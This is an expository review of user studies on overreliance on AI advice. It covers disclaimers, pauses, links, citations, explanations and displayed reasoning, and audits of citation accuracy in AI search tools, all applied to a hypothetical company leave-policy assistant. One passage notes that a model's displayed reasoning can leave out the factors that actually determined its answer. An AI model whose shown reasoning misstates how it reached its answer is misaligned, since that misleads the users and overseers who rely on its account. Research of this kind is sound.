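On the logic questions, all three additions reduced overreliance, though the disclaimer's effect was only borderline. Highlighting and the implied answer also seem to have made people less likely to follow correct advice, but those differences could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Only the disclaimer clearly improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62.

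The evidence for that success is weak. The researchers compared the ratio twelve times, testing each of three additions once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, once for each definition of following advice. Only this comparison was statistically significant, at *p* = 0.04. The disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio for the jars, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

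The implied answer is the clearest example of both rates falling together. Among people estimating the jars, it cut the rate of following wrong advice from 85% to 57% and right advice from 91% to 67%. They had to finish the sum to use the advice, and many apparently preferred to keep their first guess. If a policy assistant explained the carry-over rules but left employees to work out "five days", some would probably not use its advice for the same reason.

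Highlighting has a different effect under a stricter definition of reliance. The share of people who almost exactly adopted correct advice about the jars fell from 47% to 30%. People still moved towards the advice, but stopped short of it. Such a compromise makes sense when estimating a number of jellybeans, but an employee who is correctly told "ten days" and settles on eight is still wrong.

Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. Across the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. When the four versions were looked at separately, only highlighting clearly showed this pattern. With the disclaimer, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. This matters for the policy assistant because an employee who becomes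 surer of the ten days has less reason to open the policy.

The disclaimer hardly slowed people down. Highlighting slowed them more, and with the implied answer they spent nearly twice as long on advice about the jars as on their first attempt. People rated the advice as less helpful with each of the additions, and highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate.

Two features of the experiment limit what the company can take from it. Everyone first answered on their own, which is itself a form of friction, so even the people who saw the advice with nothing added had already stopped to think. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants who saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice could do little to verify it. A disclaimer under the policy assistant's answers could name the document to check, which might make it more useful, but it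 would appear hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, as most of these would be if the assistant is accurate.

### Expectations from branding and experience

A disclaimer competes with the company's other messages to its staff. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to tools that people reasonably take to represent an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's policy assistant. They ask whether users would notice a hallucination, a plausible statement that the organisation's own documents do not support. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. An employee told that they can save up ten days' leave might doubt the answer but not check it, or check the wrong page and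 still save up the leave.

Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly, so it is often unclear why a warning worked or failed. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. The policy assistant might show a message on first use such as "Often wrong about part-time contracts", provided somebody has measured its errors on that topic.

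Blanchard and colleagues also argue that marketing can undo a disclaimer. If the company launches the assistant as "your trusted guide to company policy", staff may assume that someone has already checked its answers. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The review found few studies of such tools in real use and describes the effect of a branded interface as understudied. A cautious company could still state the assistant's limits in the launch email as well as under the chat box.

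A warning also doesn't settle who is responsible for an error. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure probably offers an organisation limited protection.

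Experience may not replace warnings, because users learn little from errors they never discover. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of having learned which kind of chatbot they had.

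An employee who saves up ten days learns that the answer she received was wrong only months later, when the company cancels five of them. The company could shorten the delay by writing to everyone who received a wrong answer as soon as the personnel office discovers the error.

Even among people who notice errors, the effect on trust varies widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) collected people's accounts of false statements from language models. Of these people, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. One participant had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

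Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured such reactions in money. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then stated the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

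So errors reduced reliance, but not by much. Participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who disregarded their own effort, should have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Actual bids fell by 6 cents rather than 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, and some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool.

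In the study by Anthis and colleagues, bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected easy errors to put people off more, because a tool that fails at something simple is harder to predict. Easy errors did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them, so beliefs again changed without a matching change in behaviour. Staff may therefore use the policy assistant about as much after it gets the office opening hours wrong as after it makes a mistake about parental pay in two countries. The company cannot assume that staff will work out the assistant's weak topics from the errors they see.

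### Making users pause

Before it replies, the policy assistant could add friction by asking the employee how many days she thinks she can carry over. It could also delay the answer by a few seconds, require a confirmation, or ask her about her situation.

The idea of making users pause comes partly from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice before chatbots were common. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the versions that made people pause, they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. In the other versions, the advice appeared at once with an explanation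 and sometimes the AI's stated confidence.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people without friction agreed with it 64% of the time, and people with friction 48% of the time. Friction raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so friction removed only part of the harm. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly.

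Across all questions, however, people did about equally well with friction (57%) and without it (56%). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, those averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with friction and 72% without. Like a general warning, friction appears to have helped people catch wrong answers but also made them miss some right ones.

Later experiments with language models show that the design of a pause matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the AI's steps. Others had to say what would happen if the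 most important step changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for an assumption accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered a "what if" accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was clear, but neither differed reliably from the control group. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit either. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. It ranks the assumption question lowest for accuracy instead of highest, and it reverses which tasks were harder. The researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round in that analysis. Until they clarify this, the experiment supports the claim that some questions work better than others more strongly than the claim that any of them works better than a plain button.

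The policy assistant could still use this idea by asking, "This answer assumes that your manager has approved the carry-over in writing. Is that right?" The employee could read this in seconds, and it would point her to the condition she is likely to miss. A question such as "What would happen if this policy changed?" would make her think without helping her find the error. A bare confirmation box wouldn't help her find it either, because she can tick it without reading anything.

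Asking users for their own answer first has a mixed record. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites work by Zhi and colleagues in which starting a task alone, before using a language model, supported better critical thinking if people had enough time. Early access to the model tended to fix which information and positions they later considered. But Berger and colleagues found that people who have already formed a view can be too slow to give it up. A manager who thinks she knows the leave rules might learn from writing down her guess and seeing it contradicted, or she might just defend it. A new employee has no view to write down, so asking her for one mostly wastes her time.

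### The price in time and annoyance

Chen and Gero tried six kinds of friction on 24 people who were writing short paragraphs with a chatbot. One version required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another asked for the user's own tentative response first. A third hid the chatbot's text after 15 seconds, and a fourth showed it only while the user held down four keys. The last two limited the chatbot to one sentence at a time or to asking questions.

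All six versions with friction increased workload, frustration and time. People took 3.15 minutes per paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, and more than twice as long when their prompts had to meet a minimum length. On average, every version with friction took longer than writing without AI. Asking for the user's response first added the least frustration. The chatbot that only asked questions helped people remember what they had written, but it annoyed a participant who, like most people with a question about leave, already knew his argument and wanted facts to support it.

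Some participants found ways round the rules. Without thinking any harder about the task, one reached the minimum prompt length by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back in. The study did not test whether friction helped people catch errors, so it shows the drawbacks more clearly than any benefit to judgement.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which friction is worth adding. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people given wrong advice did worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues considered the "what if" question more helpful, although overreliance was highest with it. A company that chose between designs by satisfaction survey could easily pick the worse one. But it cannot ignore annoyance altogether, because staff who find the assistant tiresome can instead ask a colleague,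 who may know less.

The time spent waiting is easier to estimate. Suppose staff ask the policy assistant 1,000 questions a month, it gets 95% right, and the company adds a 30-second wait to every answer. Staff would then wait a total of 500 minutes a month. If the wait reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 64% to 48%, as friction did in the meal experiment, staff would accept 8 fewer of the 50 wrong answers, which is about an hour of waiting for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if each error would have lost someone five days of holiday, but not if most of the errors are about minor matters such as the dress code.

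At 99% accuracy, the same wait would prevent fewer than two errors a month, with more than five hours of waiting for each error prevented, and staff might also reject some correct answers out of impatience. The case for slowing down every answer weakens as the assistant improves. The company would do better to pause only on questions about leave, pay and notice periods, and to use the pause to show the condition the employee needs to check.

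## How sources and explanations change what users believe

The policy assistant can show the employee where its answer comes from instead of interrupting her. Search engines already do this routinely. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found references in 92% of Google's AI answers to non-Covid queries in 2025. A company that builds its own assistant has to decide whether to add links and whether the assistant should give reasons for its answers.

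Experiments on links seem to contradict each other. Two found that people trust an answer more when it has links, apparently even bad ones. Another found that links make people less likely to accept wrong answers.

### Links and trust ratings

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of these experiments, a preregistered study of 4,927 US adults. In January 2024 they put nine queries to Google's AI search and saved the answers. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four were about subjects such as vaccines and inflation. One group of about 800 people read the answers without links, and another read the same text with clickable links. After each answer, people rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they found it. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged the five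 ratings into a trust score.

Links raised the score by 0.091 points. This is a small effect, since ratings typically differed from the statistical model's predictions by more than a point. It is also less certain than it appears in the main analysis, which treats nine ratings by one person as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also reshuffled people among the groups at random and found that chance produced a difference this large about three times in a hundred.

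To test the effect of bad links, the researchers made a second version of seven answers, replacing one link in each. Five of the new links were broken and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the group with links saw three of the seven answers in this form. Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Aral and colleagues, who still cited the experiment as a preprint in February 2026, repeat that conclusion. But because the researchers changed only one link per answer and left any others working, the result is good evidence that readers overlook a single bad link and weaker evidence about answers whose links are all false.

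The researchers left the other two answers out of this comparison because Google had already got them wrong. The answer on inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on that subject. The answer on vaccines gave a narrower age range for a booster than its source did. Links clearly raised trust in the inflation answer, although opening the link could have exposed the mistake. This is weak evidence because it is one result from a breakdown into nine topics, but it is the closest the experiment comes to the case that worries designers, in which links raise trust in a wrong answer.

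People who had links also made about one more click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer. The software counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating questions, so it is unclear how many links people opened. They spent most of the extra time on the first three answers, but people whose first answer had a bad link did not reliably trust that answer or later ones less.

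Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who worked outside the technology industry. If the same is true at the imaginary company, links will raise trust most among staff who know little about how the assistant works.

Another group first read a short introduction to Google's AI search, including its advantages and limitations. On average, this had no effect on trust (−0.011 points), though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. They had some reason to trust the system more, since the introduction described it as able to reduce hallucinations significantly. But the introduction explained only how the system works in general, so it could not help anyone recognize that the answer about inflation was wrong.

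Li and Aral also tested highlighting statements with valid references in green and claims with conflicting evidence in orange. The colours reflected the researchers' checks, not the model's confidence. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, which was larger than the increase from links. Trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, almost all of the loss came from the orange-only version, although the paper describes both as lowering trust. People spent five seconds less on highlighted answers, so the marks do not seem to have made them read more closely.

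### Relevant and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT's answers were cut to three sentences and shown with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when participants held the mouse over it. The researchers found the citations by putting each finished answer into a search engine. For some participants, they swapped in addresses from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about mortgages. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

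Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so a single citation seems to produce most of the increase.

According to the paper, trust rose even when the citations were random, but its figures support this only weakly. Trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which puts random citations 0.13 points above none. The researchers do not report a test of this difference across all the answers. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of at least ±0.2 points, so random citations may have raised trust a little or not at all.

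Noticing the mismatch probably also doesn't explain why people trusted random citations less. People checked a citation, by holding the mouse over it, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. To produce the gap of 0.27 points, each check would have had to lower the rating by nearly three points. But answers whose random citations people checked had an average rating of 7.55, only slightly below the average for answers with no citation. The gap may partly reflect chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw relevant ones.

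Ding and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, but this is only a correlation, because participants chose which citations to check. An employee who doubts an answer about carried-over leave might check its source because of that doubt, or she might lose trust after checking and finding an irrelevant page. A complicated question could also make her both more doubtful and more likely to check. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt leads to checking, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, because participants rated each answer only once, after they had had the chance to check. An experiment could test whether checking affects trust by asking a random half of the participants to open the source.

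Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of these checks may have been accidents in which the mouse passed over a citation number, which is more likely with five numbers than with one.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults that, unlike the previous two, recorded whether people would act on an answer. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, to find out which features of an answer affected whether they relied on it. Three stood out: explanations, contradictions within explanations, and sources.

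In the main experiment, each participant answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this. Its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate.

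| What accompanied Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Without links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer sounds more plausible. Adding only links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The rise by itself could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is statistically significant. Real links are among the few additions described so far that seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than making them more or less willing to accept any answer.

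The links had this effect even though participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong and people opened a link, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. People who looked at a relevant source therefore usually still answered incorrectly. They may have had trouble finding the right sentence, because each link led to a whole page.

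People who leave links closed matter more to the designer than people who open them, because there are more of them. Microsoft's framework warns that the mere presence of sources could make these people too trusting, but their answers in this experiment show no sign of that. When Theta was wrong and people had links but opened none, they gave the right answer 24% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. If careful people are the ones who open links, excluding them should have lowered the 24% figure. The web addresses may have been informative even unopened, or seeing links may have reminded people that they could check the answer. The difference may also be due to chance.

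The best version depends on how often the AI is right. Links alone led to the most correct decisions when Theta was wrong, and links with an explanation led to the most when it was right. When the two cases are weighted by how often each occurs, links with an explanation are better if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

Suppose the policy assistant is right 95% of the time, and staff accept its answers at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong. Staff would accept 34 of these with links alone and 38 with links and explanations. They would also reject 253 right answers with links alone and 191 with both. Removing the explanations would therefore stop staff from accepting four wrong answers, but lead them to reject 62 more right ones. Real staff would probably reject far fewer, since the questions in the experiment were chosen to mislead and people had no evidence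 that Theta was reliable. Even so, the version that best protects people against wrong answers may not be the one a company should choose.

### Why the results seem to conflict

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that sources may help people identify wrong answers, and evidence that citations can raise trust when they give weak support. The experiments behind such findings differ in at least four ways.

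| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Rated the answer | Rated the answer | Submitted an answer of their own |
| Questions | Policy disputes and public issues | Anything participants chose to ask | Obscure facts |
| Links | All valid, or one replaced | Relevant or random | All real and relevant |
| Wrong answers | Two of nine, by accident | Not measured | Half, by design |

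The difference in the last row explains much of the apparent conflict. Li and Aral measured an average rise in trust across answers that were mostly not known to be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that links, if anything, also raised acceptance of right answers. The experiments would contradict each other only if links raised trust in wrong answers in one and lowered acceptance of them in the other, and only the answer about inflation hints at that.

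Trust can rise while acceptance falls. Kim and colleagues also asked participants how well Theta justified each answer. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding links raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, while acceptance fell from 78% to 68%. People's confidence in their own final answers also rose. A company that relied only on a survey would have learned that links made wrong answers look better, but missed that people accepted them less often. Rating how well an answer is justified is not quite the same as trusting it, but this result is the most direct evidence that the choice of measure matters.

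Ratings can still reflect whether a claim is correct when its source shows readers the relevant evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments on a chatbot that answers questions about data. The chatbot's citations opened a small window showing the steps of the analysis and their results. People rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and they appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. This suggests that the content of the source matters at least as much as whether researchers measure trust or behaviour.

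The sources differed in content. A participant who opened a page on Brazil's population could check whether Theta was right. A reader can learn nothing about the answer from a broken link, and an article about gun control is unlikely to settle whether gun control reduces crime. Kim and colleagues expect that broken or worthless links would not help people and might make them rely more on wrong answers, though they did not test this. Li and Aral tested bad links, but measured only ratings, clicks and time.

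*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study for a workshop in November 2025. Six people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right half of the time. Each chatbot answer had a source that either supported it or had nothing to do with it, and some answers began with "I'm not sure". People opened the source for 70% of the answers with that phrase and 30% of those without it. After opening a source, they adopted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those it did not.

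The experiment had only six participants, so its findings are preliminary. The phrase reduced adoption by four answers out of 60 when the source was relevant and by six out of 60 when it was irrelevant. The difference is only two answers, though Sohn and colleagues take it as a sign that the phrase works selectively.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Across all answers, checked and unchecked, people adopted 60% of those with a relevant source and 55% of those with an irrelevant one. For that to be true, they must have adopted nearly every unchecked answer with an irrelevant source but only about 60% of unchecked answers with a relevant one, even though they had not opened the sources in either case. The study also does not report right and wrong answers separately, so it is unclear whether checking led to better decisions. Half of the answers were right whatever their source, so someone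 who rejected an answer because its source was irrelevant may have rejected a right one.

It is harder to tell whether sources affect trust differently for questions of opinion and questions of fact. In Li and Aral's experiment, the effect of links varied between topics by more than chance would suggest. Links clearly raised trust in the answers about jobs and AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation, but not in those about the other six topics. The topics do not divide by opinion and fact, since police oversight is a disputed policy and the vaccine schedule is not. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to factual questions more than other answers, but did not report whether citations had more effect on trust in the factual answers. No experiment covered here gave people both kinds of question and recorded which answers they adopted.

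The studies also differ in what they asked participants to do, and nobody has tested whether this matters. Kim's participants had to commit to an answer, which gives people some reason to look at the evidence, while Li and Aral's participants only had to say what they thought of the text. The employee planning her leave is more like Kim's participants, since she will act on the answer.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is probably the better guide for a policy assistant whose links lead to the current policy, and it supports including the links. There is much less evidence on assistants that often cite the wrong page. If Li and Aral are right, a wrong link would still raise trust slightly, and an employee who opened it would find nothing there to correct the answer.

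### Explanations as arguments

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail a model gives for an answer. A model can also give supporting detail for a wrong answer. The researchers produced Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was right and, separately, why the wrong one was right. ChatGPT produced an explanation in both cases, and each kind made people more likely to agree with the answer it supported.

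*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) shows that a model's arguments also shift people's judgments on questions of common sense, where people should need little help. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. Some of the raters also saw a model's argument for the answer, against it, or both, and their ratings shifted. An employee who has never read the leave policy knows less about it than most people know about everyday life, so she may be easier to persuade.

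Some people notice when an explanation contradicts itself, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them.

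That comparison used three questions, and the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions. The result agrees with Park and colleagues' experiment, in which readers reported contradictions far more often than omissions. But if an explanation leaves out the manager's approval, the employee has no contradiction to find.

People can also rely on explanations instead of checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full text, passages that software had retrieved from it, and a language model's explanation. The explanations let people decide quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. Some preliminary evidence suggested that the problem was worse for complex answers. In Kim's experiment, people opened links slightly less often when there was also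 an explanation (about 24% of the time, compared with 28% without one), though the difference could be due to chance.

Asking people which explanation they prefer may not reveal the problem. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people choose the more trustworthy of two responses generated from retrieved documents, as the policy assistant's are, and measured how explanations changed their judgements. These judgements did not always match the quality of the responses.

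### Displayed reasoning

Some models generate a long series of intermediate steps before the final answer, and many chatbots display a version of these steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cautions against reading the steps as a record of how the model reached its conclusion, citing evidence that they can leave out the factors that determined the answer. Users also often see a rewritten version of the steps. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary.

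*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice flaws in displayed reasoning. Each of the 68 participants checked six factual claims with help from a language model. The reasoning was sound for half of the claims, and the researchers had put a mistake in it for the other half. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, some with one expressing doubt, and some with neither. Participants saw the reasoning immediately, after a short delay, or when they pressed a button.

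Participants accepted the model's answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed. A confident closing sentence raised acceptance to 96%, and a doubtful one lowered it to 84%. One sentence about the model's certainty therefore had a slightly larger effect than a mistake in the reasoning. When and how the reasoning appeared made no clear difference, but each group in that comparison had only 22 or 23 people.

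The drop from 94% to 86% does not prove that displayed reasoning helps people catch errors, because in the example the paper gives, the model's answer is right in both versions. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then places it on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. A person who rejects the answer because of this contradiction rejects a right answer. If the other questions worked the same way, the experiment measured a loss of trust in right answers and provides little evidence about whether people would catch wrong ones.

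The study by Sun and colleagues also cannot show whether designers should display reasoning at all, because every participant had some reasoning available, although those with the button could leave it hidden. Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none, but they had no comparison group without reasoning.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* included a group who saw no explanation. Compared with that group, people who saw the model's reasoning were more likely to trust wrong answers. They were also among the most likely to trust right ones, so displayed reasoning seems to have increased trust whether or not the answer was correct. Explanations written after the answer also increased trust in wrong answers. People given dual explanations, two instead of one, remained fairly good at recognising both right and wrong answers.

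Sun's participants said they used the reasoning to check the answer. Several wanted separate steps so they could see where a mistake occurred, and the researchers recommend tying each step to quoted evidence. For the policy assistant, the steps might be that section 4 covers carried-over leave, that it allows five days, and that the employee can therefore carry over five days. Each step is true and follows from the one before. But the employee could check them all and still not learn that she needs her manager's approval, unless the quotation from section 4 is long enough to include that requirement.

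## Making citations accurate and easy to check

Participants in Kim's study had links to real, relevant pages, but most of those who opened one when the AI was wrong still answered incorrectly. A company that adds links to its policy assistant therefore also needs to know how often the linked pages support the assistant's claims, and to make the relevant sentence quick to find.

### Auditing the citations in an answer

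*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures of citation support that later audits have adapted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

To calculate them, an auditor splits the answer into claims, skipping sentences that state nothing about the world, such as an offer of further help. Obvious statements stay in, because readers differ in what they find obvious. The auditor then reads the pages cited for each claim and asks whether someone could fairly repeat the claim with "according to these pages" in front of it. In this invented example, the policy assistant has given a longer answer about carried-over leave, with five claims and six citations:

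| Claim | What the cited pages say | Claim fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. You can carry over five days | Leave policy, section 4: allows five days | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. You must use them by the end of March | Section 4: gives that date. Holiday calendar: lists only public holidays | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3. Part-time staff can carry over fewer days and must apply on a form | Part-time policy: fewer days. Forms page: the form | Yes, by the two pages together | 2 of 2 |
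| 4. The company pays you for any days you lose | Sick-leave page: nothing on the subject | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5. Your balance appears in the payroll system | No citation | No | None to count |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. The two citations for claim 3 each cover half of it. Liu and colleagues count partial citations like these as supporting a claim if together they cover all of it and no single citation does.

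An assistant can score well on either recall or precision and still cite badly. If it attached every company document to every sentence, recall would be high but precision would be very low. If it cited section 4 once, correctly, and left its other four claims without links, precision would be 100% but recall would be 20%.

The scores also depend on how the auditor splits the answer. Claim 3 could count as two claims, one about the number of days and one about the form. The answer would then have six claims, four of them supported, and recall would rise to 67% without any change to the text. Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, which is simpler, but a half-supported sentence then gets no credit for recall. A company that compares two versions of its assistant has to split both sets of answers the same way.

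*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares each claim with every source the answer lists, including sources cited only for other claims. This separates claims that are missing a citation from claims that no listed source supports, a distinction the recall score does not make. If the forms page explains where employees can see their balance, claim 5 only needs a link to that page. If no document supports claim 4, the assistant should not make it.

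Neither recall nor precision is likely to reveal that the employee needs her manager's written approval. Claim 1 passes because Section 4 does allow five days, and the answer makes no claim about approval for the auditor to check. A stricter auditor could mark claim 1 down for leaving out an important condition. Both measures also test only whether an answer matches its sources, so an answer that faithfully cites last year's policy would score 100%.

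### Recent error rates

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect that some engines copied closely from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text.

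Those systems are now old, but several audits from 2025 and 2026 cover newer ones. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine AI search and research tools. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from online forums. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had models search the web and write research reports. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on unsolved biomedical questions. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, examined the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged four assistants' answers to news questions.

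| Audit | What it judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations from nine search and research tools | 31% to 79% accurate, depending on the tool |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations from ten models | 69% faithful to the source (55% to 88%, depending on the model) |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations in reports by 11 leading commercial models | 39% to 77% supported the claim, depending on the model |
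| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations from three models | 37% supported the claim fully and 47% partly |
| Oumi | Claims in Google's AI Overviews | 67% supported |
| EBU | 2,709 answers to news questions | 31% had a significant sourcing problem |

The EBU's figure is for whole answers, so it is not comparable with the rates for single claims or citations. One bad citation can make a whole answer count as faulty. If an answer has five claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, all five will be supported only 59% of the time.

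Sourcing quality can differ widely between systems in the same audit. In the EBU's study, 72% of the answers from Google's Gemini had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18% instead of 31%. The broadcasters collected these answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of the assistants, which they asked to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. That request may explain some of the odder results. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but support nothing.

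Dead links are a smaller problem. Onweller and colleagues tested 11 commercial models and found that at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were on the right subject. An employee who glanced at a linked page would usually notice nothing wrong, even when the page did not support the claim.

Studies disagree about how often a source supports only part of a claim, the fault most like the missing approval requirement. Almost half the citations in *OpenBioRQ* had partial support, but Seo and colleagues found that most citations had either full support or none. The difference may arise because the questions in *OpenBioRQ* are about unsolved biomedical problems, which a paper is unlikely to settle.

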